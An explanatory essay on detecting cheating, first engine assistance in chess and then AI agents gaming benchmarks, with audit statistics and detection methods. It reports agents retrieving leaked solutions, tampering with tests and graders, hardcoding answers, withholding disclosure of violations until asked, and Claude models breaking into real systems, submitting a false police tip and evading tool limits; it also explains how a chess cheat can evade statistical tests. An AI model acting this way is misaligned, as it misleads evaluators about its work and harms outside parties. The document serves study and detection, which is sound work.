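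### What a few moves are worth

*On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026), later retitled *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured how much occasional engine help raised a player's score in games between engines. Both players were copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500. A third copy, set to its maximum rating of 3190, could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. Without help, White averaged 0.51 points per game, slightly more than half because White moves first.

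The gain depends mainly on when the helper steps in. When it stepped in at random, even five moves raised White's average score only to 0.585. Keren then had the helper compare, before each move, White's expected score from the moves White was likely to play with that from its own move, and step in if the difference exceeded a threshold. When it could help only once, the best threshold was 0.205 points. With three interventions, the best thresholds rose from 0.133 for the first to 0.193 for the last.

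A more sophisticated method compares the value of helping now with the expected value of saving the help for later. These are White's average scores:

| Assisted moves allowed | Random moments | Thresholds | Now compared with later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | – |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | – |
| 5 | 0.585 | – | – |

Under the Elo formula, a player who scores 0.705 is performing about 150 points above the opponent, and one who scores 0.822 is performing about 265 points above. Each extra move of help adds less than the one before. With a limit of three moves, the helper used all three in only 44% of games.

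Humans would probably gain less, because they more often fail to convert an advantage. Keren compared the engines with Lichess players rated 1500–1520. From positions at move 30 where White's expected score was 0.75, the engines averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64. The average gap across positions was about 0.08. Subtracting this from the score with one assisted move leaves about 0.63, still equivalent to an advantage of about 90 rating points.

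Keren's helper can recognise the best moment to intervene because it examines every position and can predict how White is likely to play. A player with a phone would have to check it throughout the game to do the same, which an arbiter would be more likely to notice. An accomplice following a live broadcast could avoid this by signalling only once or twice. Grandmasters make fewer serious errors than a 1500-rated engine, so a single correction may help them less on average, but Keren did not test stronger players.

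### How little trace it leaves

Suppose a player uses an engine for two moves in each of nine rounds, always in hard positions. The player faces 200 positions in the tournament, 40 of them hard. An honest player of the same rating matches the engine's move 25% of the time in the hard positions and 56.25% of the time in the other 160. Such a player should therefore make 10 + 90 = 100 matches on average, with a standard deviation of 6.85.

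The cheat copies 18 moves and would have found 4.5 of them anyway, so the engine adds 13.5 matches. That raises the z-score by about 2.0, or by 1.7 to 1.8 after the correction for dependent moves. FIDE requires a z-score of 2.50 even when the statistics only support other evidence. The z-score for average deficit may rise more, since the engine prevents serious errors in these positions.

The cheat can hide the extra matches by playing the engine's second choice on 13 or 14 other moves where it is almost as good as the first. This brings the number of matches back to about 100 and the z-score back to about 0, and it barely hurts the player's results. Critics had raised the problem of help on a few critical moves by 2013, when Regan replied in *Littlewood's Law* that an insignificant score would end the matter.

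### Why a total can't reveal the pattern

In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Christian Turk and Nicholas Polson of the University of Chicago prove that no total of this kind can distinguish a player who excels in hard positions from one who excels in easy ones. They take a finished game, keep its positions in order, and reassign the move records among them, so that a match with the engine or a loss of 30 centipawns recorded at one position is now assigned to another.

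Rearranging the records doesn't change the number of matches. The expected number, Σ r_t, and the variance, Σ r_t(1 − r_t), depend only on the positions, so they don't change either. The z-score therefore stays the same, however suspicious the new arrangement looks. The average centipawn loss also stays the same, because it is the sum of the same losses divided by the same number of moves.

Keeping the average centipawn loss unchanged hurts a cheat's results much more than only hiding how often their moves match the engine's. The cheat has to give back elsewhere every pawn of advantage that the engine saves in a hard position. Doing so is least harmful when the game is already decided, but Regan's model shrinks deficits in such positions, so errors there do less to disguise the help. A cheat who keeps every total unchanged is therefore a useful mathematical example but would probably not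 be very successful.

The proof also applies only to totals over all positions. Regan's formula works equally well for a subset, provided that the analyst chooses it without looking at the player's moves. In the example above, the expected number of matches in the 40 hard positions is 10, with a standard deviation of 2.74. The cheat averages 23.5 matches there, a z-score of 4.9, and playing second-best moves in the easy positions doesn't lower that score.

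Turk and Polson do not compare their method with this simpler test. The simpler test relies on the model's predictions for hard positions, which may be wrong because the model doesn't fully capture how hard a position is for a human. If honest players found the engine's move in 35% of these positions instead of the predicted 25%, they would average a z-score of 1.5.

### Measuring whether accuracy follows difficulty

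Turk and Polson's own solution is to measure the order in which difficulty and accuracy rise and fall. At each move, they record the time elapsed in the game, the complexity of the position (the spread of the engine's scores for its top moves), the quality of the move (the negative centipawn loss), and the number of engine matches so far.

These records trace a path, and a branch of mathematics called rough-path theory describes paths by a list of numbers called the signature. The first numbers give the overall change in each quantity and say nothing about the order. The next ones include the Lévy area, which depends on which of two quantities tends to change first. For complexity c and quality q, it is

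A = ½ Σ (c_{t−1} q_t − c_t q_{t−1}).

In a made-up game of five moves, only the third position is hard, so complexity is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The player makes one excellent move, with a quality of 1, and four ordinary ones, each with a quality of 0.

| Where the excellent move comes | Total quality | Lévy area |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the hard position | 1 | −½ |
| In the hard position | 1 | 0 |
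| Just after the hard position | 1 | +½ |

The total is the same in every case, but the area is positive only when the good move comes after the hard position. Turk and Polson expect honest games to have an average area near zero, because an honest player's errors occur in the hard positions themselves. In their model of cheating, an engine-quality move comes one move after a hard position, which makes the average area positive.

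The delay is hard to justify. Someone who looks up the answer to a hard position will normally play it in that position. The table shows that the area is then zero, the same as for an honest blunder in that position. The main measure would therefore miss the most natural form of selective cheating.

The method may still catch some of it. Turk and Polson calculate an area for each of the six pairs of their four quantities, and the area between complexity and the running count of matches does respond to a match in the hard position. In the five-move game, such a match gives an area of +½, the same as a match one move later. But their published results depend almost entirely on the delayed pattern. In one test, all six areas together gave an AUROC of 0.624, and the area between complexity and quality alone gave 0.619.

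The test measures how far a new game's six areas lie from the average of 800 simulated honest games, allowing for normal variation. The game's p-value is the share of those honest games that lie at least as far from the average. Even when assistance is heavy, the test's AUROC on a single game is only 0.71, so it has to combine many games to have useful power.

### Betting against honest play

An e-process combines evidence from the chess games by treating it as money won by betting. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the honest model. Before each observation, the gambler chooses a bet that cannot make money on average if the model is true. The e-value is the factor by which the bet multiplies the money. The gambler stakes everything each time, so the fortune is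 the product of all the e-values so far.

Suppose the gambler suspects that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A suitable bet multiplies the money by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after tails. If the coin is fair, the average factor is 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and sees 60 heads in 100 tosses ends with 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about $7.50. With 65 heads, the gambler ends with about $57.

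To limit false alarms to a share α, the tester raises the alarm when the fortune reaches 1/α, which is $100 for a limit of 1%. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, guarantees that the fortune has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100 if the player is honest and the model of honest play is correct. The bets are then fair, so they cannot turn one dollar into more than one dollar on average, whatever the rule for stopping. If a gambler who stops at $100 got there more than 1% of the time, the average would exceed a dollar.

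The tester can therefore check the evidence after every game by a chess player, or every attempt by an AI agent, and stop at any time. If an analyst instead repeats an ordinary 1% test after every game and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive soon rises well above 1%. This mistake is common in science too. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

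Being able to stop at any time reduces power somewhat. To catch half of the coins that land heads 60% of the time, a single test with a 1% false-positive rate needs about 135 tosses of each coin, while the gambler needs nearly 200. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) also notes that e-processes often lose substantial power when the maximum number of observations is fixed.

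A tournament has a known number of rounds, so officials could recover some of that power. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a tester who commits to a maximum number of observations can set the alarm threshold below 1/α and still stop early. The limit on false alarms may no longer hold if the tester continues past that maximum, so the lower threshold is less suitable for an online account that someone may use for years.

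### A match that triggers the alarm at game 10

Turk and Polson convert each game's p-value into a betting factor with the formula

f(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²).

Honest games should produce every p-value between 0 and 1 equally often, so the average factor is exactly 1. Turk and Polson give it as 0.964, which would also satisfy the rule that the bet must not make money on average. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 4.45, while an ordinary p-value of 0.5 reduces it by 36%.

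They trace one simulated match in which the player gets heavy assistance and the alarm is set at 100:

| Game | p-value | Factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.88 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 1.15 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 45.25 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.64 | 28.92 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 1.06 | 30.53 |
| 7 | 0.720 | 0.56 | 17.08 |
| 8 | 0.393 | 0.70 | 11.95 |
| 9 | 0.270 | 0.81 | 9.73 |
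| 10 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 172.64 |
| 11 | 0.011 | 4.15 | 715.58 |
| 12 | 0.491 | 0.64 | 460.27 |

Games 4 and 10 provide nearly all the evidence. The other eight games up to the alarm have a combined factor of 0.55, so on their own they would make the player look slightly more honest than at the start.

Game 10 was much more unusual than game 4, but both received a factor of 17.75. This is the maximum when the comparison group has 800 honest games, because the smallest possible p-value is then about 1 in 800. The cap makes the test conservative, and honest games in the simulations had an average factor of 0.89 instead of 1. It also means that no single game, however extreme, can trigger the alarm. To match the false-positive rate of FIDE's 5.00 threshold, the alarm threshold would have to be about 3.5 million, which would take at least six games with the maximum factor to reach.

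### How much help the method can detect

Turk and Polson also simulated a selective cheat who plays engine-quality moves only in the hardest positions. Each match had 40 games of 40 moves, and the alarm threshold was again 100.

| Assisted moves per game | Share of cheats flagged within 40 games |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

A cheat who copies five moves per game has copied 200 by the end of the match and will almost certainly go undetected. In Keren's experiment, two well-chosen moves per game were enough for a player to perform about 265 points above an equal opponent. The method therefore has almost no power to detect the small amounts of help that make selective cheating attractive. Turk and Polson acknowledge this and warn that the absence of an alarm is not evidence of innocence.

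The time to detection depends on how fast the evidence grows. If c is the average logarithm of each game's factor, the product should reach the alarm threshold after about ln(1/α)/c games. Under heavy assistance c was 0.313, which predicts 14.7 games, and the actual median was 14. The formula is less reliable when the evidence grows slowly. With moderate assistance it predicts 158 games, but 46% of those matches triggered the alarm within 60 games.

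A player can also avoid detection by cheating in only some games. An honest game lowers the logarithm of the product by 0.295 on average, so it typically shrinks the product by about a quarter. After 20 honest games, the product is about 0.003, and a player who then starts cheating heavily needs around 34 more games to reach the alarm threshold of 100, compared with 15 for someone who cheats from the start. If the player cheats in fewer than about half of the games, the product tends to shrink over time and may never reach the threshold.

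Officials could reduce the first problem by dividing the initial dollar among bets that start at different games. Ramdas and colleagues show that a weighted average of e-values is also an e-value if the weights are chosen before seeing the data. With 40 equal bets, the one that starts at game 21 has a fortieth of the money and must grow 4,000-fold to trigger the alarm by itself. At the same rate of growth, that takes about 27 games of heavy cheating instead of 34. Dividing the dollar doesn't help much against a player who cheats in every third game.

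### Combining totals with order

Totals and order-sensitive measures are good at detecting different kinds of cheating. To show this, Turk and Polson simulated one cheat who got a little help on every move and another whose good moves they had rearranged without changing any total. These are the AUROCs for single games:

| Type of cheating | Totals only | Order only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.987 |
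| Good moves rearranged | 0.489 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

The combined detector loses little in either case, which is a good reason to use both kinds of measure. A cheat who changes how they use the engine to avoid one measure may become easier to catch with the other.

The exact figures deserve less confidence. An AUROC of 1.000 means totals separated every assisted game from every honest one after 40 moves, so the "little" help must have been substantial. The figure of 0.949 for rearranged games is also much higher than in another of their experiments, where they simulated honest games with Magnus Carlsen's average centipawn loss and match rate, then rearranged the moves. The order-sensitive measure had an AUROC of only about 0.75 in that experiment, and the e-process caught 61% of the cheats within 40 games. Turk and Polson don't explain the difference.

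Evidence other than the moves could strengthen a case. Regan combines two independent z-scores of equal weight by adding them and dividing by √2. If a player scores 3.5 for move quality and 3.5 for behaviour such as window switching, the combined score is 4.95, which is nearly FIDE's threshold for over-the-board chess, though neither score would be enough alone. As with Chess.com's combined signals, this is valid only if the two scores are independent in honest play.

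### Whether the results would hold for real players

All of these results come from simulated games. Turk and Polson built the delay between difficulty and accuracy into their simulated cheaters, then tested a measure designed to detect that delay. The simulations show that the measure works if cheaters behave this way, but they provide no evidence that real cheaters do.

Honest players may also produce the pattern. A player who thinks for ten minutes in a hard position often works out the next few moves and then plays them accurately. Regan already corrects his z-scores for such runs of related moves. If these runs are common, honest games will have positive areas too, and the difference between honest and assisted games will be smaller than in the simulations. Turk and Polson propose testing the method on public games with engine moves added by researchers, who would then know which games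 contain help.

Ville's inequality also requires an accurate model of honest play. For a real player, the comparison games must be honest and reflect how the player performs now. A player who has improved, changed openings or switched to faster games may look unusual for innocent reasons. If such a change halved every p-value, the average factor under the formula would be 1.44 instead of 1. The gambler would then make money on average from an honest player, and the 1% limit would no longer apply.

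Even with a perfect model, the guarantee applies to each player separately. With α = 0.01, an organisation that monitors 100,000 honest players could have up to 1,000 false alarms, or about 100 for every real cheat if one player in 10,000 cheats. The method needs no correction as the number of games per player grows, but it does need one as the number of players grows, although Turk and Polson write that it doesn't.

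One proposal is to average the players' products to control the overall error rate, but the average tests only whether everyone is honest. An average of 100 or more is evidence that someone cheated, but it doesn't identify who. The average can also miss a cheat. If one player out of 100 has a product of 5,000 and the others are near zero, the average is about 50, too low to raise an alarm.

To expect at most one false alarm among 100,000 honest players, the organisation has to raise each player's alarm threshold from 100 to 100,000. The predicted time to detect a heavily assisted player then increases from about 15 games to 37, or roughly four nine-round tournaments.

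## Auditing the record of an agent's actions

Unlike a chess player, an AI agent leaves a record of nearly everything it does, and an auditor can search that record for illegitimate steps. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 attempts that had passed their tasks to find how many were unearned passes, in which the agent got full credit without a real solution to the intended task, and how many of those involved deliberate cheating.

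The attempts come from 29 cohorts, each pairing one model with one of five benchmarks (sets of test tasks). In one benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, agents repair bugs in real software projects. The audit leaves out failed attempts because they earned no credit, so it can't show how often agents tried to cheat and still failed the task.

### Two judges with opposite aims

The audit has four steps:

1. An ordinary program scans the trajectory for suspicious actions, such as searching the project's history, contacting outside websites or touching files that the grader uses. If the agent looked at the history, the program also compares what it saw there with what it submitted.
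2. A language model, the first judge, reads the trajectory, the scan's flags, the verifier's output and the submission. It labels the pass legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation, meaning deliberate cheating.
3. A second judge tests the opposite conclusion. If the first judge found the pass legitimate, the second tries to establish a violation, without seeing the first verdict. If the first judge found the pass unearned, the second checks whether the evidence supports that, and it sees both the verdict and the reasons for it.
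4. If the two judges disagree, a different model makes the final decision.

The judges read every passing attempt, even if the scan finds nothing. This matters because a fixed scan can only find methods that its designers anticipated. The judges also treat a pass as legitimate unless they find evidence against it, much as FIDE does for players below the z-score threshold.

In its most prominent cases, Chess.com similarly assigns analysts to argue for and against closing an account. A second judge who sees the first judge's reasons can check each claim, but may also accept a wrong accusation more readily. Disagreements changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases, or about 300 trajectories. The whole audit found unearned passes on 313 tasks, counting each model separately, so its results depend heavily on the second judge and the arbiter.

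### Mechanism, intent and effect on the grade

An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the trajectory contains direct evidence of three things:

- **Mechanism:** the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** the agent knowingly chose to do this, unless the act is deceptive by its nature.
- **Relevance to the grade:** the act affected the reward or the submitted answer, or the agent meant it to.

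In one case, an agent had to write tests for a software project. It found the project's own version of the test file online, asked for the "verbatim" text and reproduced its details. The retrieval is how the agent cheated, the request for verbatim text is evidence of intent, and the copied details connect the cheating to the grade.

In another case, an agent wrote all seven tests the task called for but put them in a new file instead of the required one, and still got credit. Luo and colleagues count this pass as unearned but attribute it to a weakness in the task or the verifier, because nothing suggests the agent was trying to cheat.

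Every unearned pass makes a benchmark score less accurate, but the violations are the ones to count when judging whether a model cheats. GPT-5.1 Codex had only 2 violations among the 104 SWE-Bench Pro tasks it passed, but 29 other unearned passes. Fable 5 had violations on 9.5% of the matched tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, and unearned passes of either kind on 48%.

The unearned label also includes attempts outside its definition, in which the agent edited files unrelated to the task or tried to cheat but gained nothing. The agent may have solved the task properly in these attempts, so subtracting every unearned pass from a score could understate the model's ability.

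Intent is usually the hardest of the three to establish, because much of the evidence is what the model wrote while working, which is less reliable than the commands it ran. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later tested new monitors on the record, and those that relied on the model's reasoning would have missed the incident because they accepted that reasoning. Anthropic had initially accepted it too, and has since said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

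### Violations on SWE-Bench Pro

Violations rose sharply on SWE-Bench Pro and then fell in the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The first three models in this table are Anthropic's, and the other three are OpenAI's:

| Model | Tasks tried | Tasks passed | With a violation | With no unearned pass | Violation rate on matched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 44 | 24% |
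| Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 13 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 32 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 73 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 31 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 92 | 0% |

The last column compares models from the same company on tasks they had all passed, because some tasks offer easier shortcuts than others. Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 both passed 49 tasks. Opus 4.7 had violations on 12 of them, and Fable 5 on 36. Fable 5.1 passed only 36 of the 49 and had violations on 4 of those, a rate of 11%.

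Matching tasks in this way can exaggerate an improvement. A model that stops cheating may fail tasks it used to pass by cheating, and those tasks no longer count toward its violation rate. Fable 5 had violations on 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 no longer passed. But on the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67%, so this effect explains only about 7 points of the 62-point fall.

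Opus 4.7 also had more attempts than Fable 5, three per task instead of one, and a single violation in any of them was enough to count the task against it. If it cheated in just one attempt at each of the 12 tasks counted against it, it cheated in 8% of its attempts. The true increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may therefore be larger than the table shows.

The most serious problem is that the models did not all run under the same conditions. Luo and colleagues used existing records and did not equalise access to project histories or the internet. Most of the recent decline came from less use of leaked solutions and similar material. Across the five benchmarks, such violations fell from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer models may have been less inclined to look for answers, or the answers may have been harder to reach. Luo and colleagues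 therefore don't attribute the decline to better alignment, meaning behaviour closer to what the models' developers intend.

A real change in behaviour is plausible, since Gray Swan found very little cheating by the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Auditing the failed attempts would help settle whether there was one. If a model still looked for the answer but was blocked from reaching it, the search would be in its record.

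Violation rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro accounts for 138 of the study's 196 violations but only 6 of its 29 cohorts. On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require online tools, no model's violation rate exceeded 4%. A high rate on one benchmark may therefore be due as much to the shortcuts available as to the model.

### What the audit does to a score

Removing unearned passes can reverse a ranking. Fable 5 passed 74% of its SWE-Bench Pro tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 51%, but the audit accepted 32 of Fable 5.1's passes and 13 of Fable 5's. GPT-6 Astra passed eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol but had about three times as many accepted passes. The OpenAI comparison may be less fair, because both older models in it passed all 104 tasks, which suggests that the sample favoured tasks they were known to pass.

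A violation also doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the task honestly. Cursor audited 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 Max and found that the model looked up the original repair online in 57% of them and searched for it in the project's history in 9%, according to Luo and colleagues. When Cursor blocked those sources, the model's score fell by only 14 points, so many of the attempts in which it looked up the answer would probably have passed anyway. Blocking the sources measured how much the score depended on them, which the audit's count of violations did not.

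### The human check

To check the judges, two of the study's authors independently labelled 39 trajectories. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 of them (87%). However, Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.25, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement if nearly all the cases get the same label. Given how often each author used each label, they would have agreed on about 83% of cases by chance, so

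κ = (0.872 − 0.829) / (1 − 0.829) = 0.25.

The published figures also show what the sample contained. One author was stricter in every disagreement. Given that and the 34 agreements, a kappa of 0.25 is possible only if the authors agreed on one label 33 times and on the other once. The more common label must be "unearned", because the authors agreed in only 31 cases when they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes. If they had already agreed that 33 passes were legitimate, they would still have agreed in at least 33 cases.

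The automated audit gave the same label as the authors in all 31 of those cases, but only one was a legitimate pass, so the comparison provides almost no information about the false-positive rate. Even with no errors on the 30 unearned passes, the audit's true error rate on such passes could be nearly 10%. The comparison also leaves out the eight cases on which the authors disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

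The audit's own results are better evidence that it seldom flags honest work. On MCP Atlas, it found violations in only 9 of 1,937 passed tasks, counting each model separately. Even if all nine were mistakes, the false-positive rate would be about 0.5%. On SWE-Bench Pro, where searching a project's history can be ordinary work, it found none in GPT-6 Astra's 96 passed tasks, though with so few tasks the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 4%.

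These figures don't show how many violations the audit missed. Measuring that requires known cases of cheating, as it does for chess detectors. Researchers can obtain such cases by building tasks that record when an agent cheats.

### Does cheating go with success?

An audit can also show whether attempts that include a suspicious behaviour pass more often than others. *The Verification Horizon* reports this comparison for one of the Qwen team's models on software repair tasks. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and switched off internet access wherever the task didn't need it.

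| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Retrieving solution artifacts, such as the original repair | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up outside fixes | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.25% | 41.47% |

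Attempts that retrieved solution artifacts succeeded 72.34% of the time, compared with about 59.4% for attempts that didn't. The correlation between retrieval and success is only 0.054, largely because retrieval is rare. If retrieval caused the whole difference, it would add about one pass per 180 attempts, but about one attempt in 32 both retrieved an artifact and passed. As with Chess.com's estimate for Titled Tuesday, the number of extra good results may be much smaller than the number of cases that involved cheating.

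The association doesn't prove that retrieval caused the extra success. A well-known project may have repairs that are easy to find and code that the model already understands, so its tasks would have both more retrieval and more honest passes. But if agents look for the answer mainly when they are stuck, retrieval may help more than the 13-point difference suggests.

For the same reason, a low success rate among tampered attempts doesn't show that tampering is useless. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, 70 at easy tasks and 30 at hard ones. Without tampering, it passes 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. In 8 of the hard attempts it tampers with the tests, which raises its chance of passing to 40%. Its expected success rate is then about 61% overall and 40% when it tampers. Tampering therefore correlates with failure, even though it makes the model four times as likely to pass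 a hard task.

*The Verification Horizon* takes the low success rates as a sign that securing the environment had made several kinds of cheating less effective. That may be right, but the rates in the table could also be low because agents tamper as a last resort. Comparing attempts at the same task would remove the effect of differences between tasks, though agents might still cheat mainly in attempts that were going badly. A more convincing test would be to block the shortcut in randomly chosen attempts and compare the success rates.

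The table is more useful for deciding what to investigate. Retrieval has the highest success rate of the listed behaviours, so the passes that involved it are a good place to start. Searching the project's history is about five times as common, but much of it may be honest work.

### How late an audit can find an incident

A complete record is useful only if someone examines it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evading the limits of its own web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

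One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip there on 18 July, while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had not known about the tip, which was in the website's records, marked as spam. Anthropic may have found the incident before notifying the police, so detection took at most 81 days.

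Anthropic took even longer to find one of the four break-ins. It disclosed three of them on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises. The earliest of these dated from April, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports, and two of the three affected organisations said they had not noticed anything. The fourth had happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while it was collecting transcripts for METR to review. The original scan had missed it because the search for exercises with internet access had overlooked a set of transcripts, so even a perfect judge would not have received the record it needed to detect the incident.

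Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. Regan also runs a quick screening before his full test, but Anthropic's scan looked for an opportunity to do harm rather than an unusual result. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This did not rule out less serious incidents like the false tip.

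How much a delay matters depends on what the agent did. A developer can correct a benchmark score months later, much as Chess.com refunds rating points, but can't undo a break-in. To prevent further incidents, Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

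## Tasks designed to make cheating visible

Chess arbiters can check for cheating without relying on the moves, by searching players for phones and scanning the playing hall for radio signals. Chess.com uses Proctor to watch players at home.

Unlike chess investigators, evaluators of AI agents write the tasks, so they can build one that an agent can pass only by cheating, or plant an exploit that records its own use. Such tasks also provide known cases of cheating for testing monitors.

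### Impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of ordinary programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. One task asks for a function that counts certain integers in a range. For one input the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. This is a "one-off" task, in which a single expected value is wrong. In "conflicting" tasks, an added test contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification and report any flawed tests, so any solution that passes violates them.

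The benchmark contains 103 programming-contest problems and 349 repairs to real software, each in a one-off and a conflicting version. GPT-5, now an old model, passed 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test input or created objects that counted as equal to anything.

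A pass is very strong evidence that the agent broke the specification. An accidental bug could produce the one wrong value that the test requires, but the program would also have to pass every other test. A pass doesn't show that the agent tried to hide anything. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on the contest problems and recorded 55 violations, all by code written to fit the altered test. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed this in all 55 cases. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cases.

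Impossible tasks don't measure how often an agent cheats when it could succeed honestly, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats as a separate question. They also miss agents that try to cheat but still fail the tests.

The altered tests need checking. Zhong and colleagues discarded a software repair task if either the original repair or an unchanged program passed its altered tests. But both also fail when the test file doesn't run, so this check misses broken files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 54 of 348 one-off repair tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file. An agent can pass such a task only by repairing or replacing the file, so including these tasks probably makes the measured violation rate too low.

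Every pass is a known violation, so Zhong and colleagues could use the passes to test monitors. Two older Claude models caught 86–89% of the violations on contest problems but only 42–65% on software repairs. The monitor missed some violations because the agents had justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility".

### What 200 impossible tasks can establish

Suppose an agent passes 30 of 200 impossible tasks, a violation rate of 15%. A 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate p for which 15% is within 1.96 standard deviations of p:

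|0.15 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200).

For an agent with 30 violations in 200 tasks, solving for p gives a range from 10.7% to 20.6%. For an agent with 20 violations, the range is 6.6% to 14.9%. These ranges overlap, so 200 tasks are barely enough to distinguish agents with observed rates of 15% and 10%.

Suppose the agent passes none of the 200. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.5%, though a rate of 1.5% would still mean 15,000 violations in a million such attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives roughly the same bound. Ghosh saw no concealed failures in 36 runs of a small model, but with so few runs the upper bound is still about 8%.

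These calculations assume independent tasks of a similar kind. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, or 21.7%, with an interval from 16.3% to 28.2%. But the 180 tasks were 90 contest problems, each in a one-off and a conflicting version. Sonnet passed 43% of the one-off tasks and none of the conflicting ones, so the combined rate describes neither version. Opus 5.5 passed 5 of the same 180 tasks, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120.

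Results also depend on the instructions. On 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet's violations fell from 22 to 8 when Ghosh added a notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and to 6 with the sentence "This session is recorded." An instruction not to write special cases for the tests reduced them to 1. Sonnet passed about as many of the original, solvable tasks as before. Zhong and colleagues found a larger effect with GPT-5, whose violation rate on conflicting contest problems fell from 92% to 1% under stricter instructions.

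### Hidden tests

On a solvable task, an evaluator can hide some of the tests. Code that only fits the visible tests should then fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this with 154 hard contest problems, hiding 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem. The agents could read and edit the remaining tests and didn't know about the hidden ones.

Gabor and colleagues tested three coding agents running 2025 models. On the 145 problems with sound tests, nine solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two of these were reward hacking, and three were heuristics that worked on many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests rarely flagged honest solutions, but nearly half of the flags were wrong.

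The hidden tests also failed to detect three heuristic solutions, which passed every test. Some agents hardcoded the answers to a few visible tests and failed the rest, so there was no gap between their visible and hidden test scores to measure.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests on 30 much larger programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. The "reward hacking gap" is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

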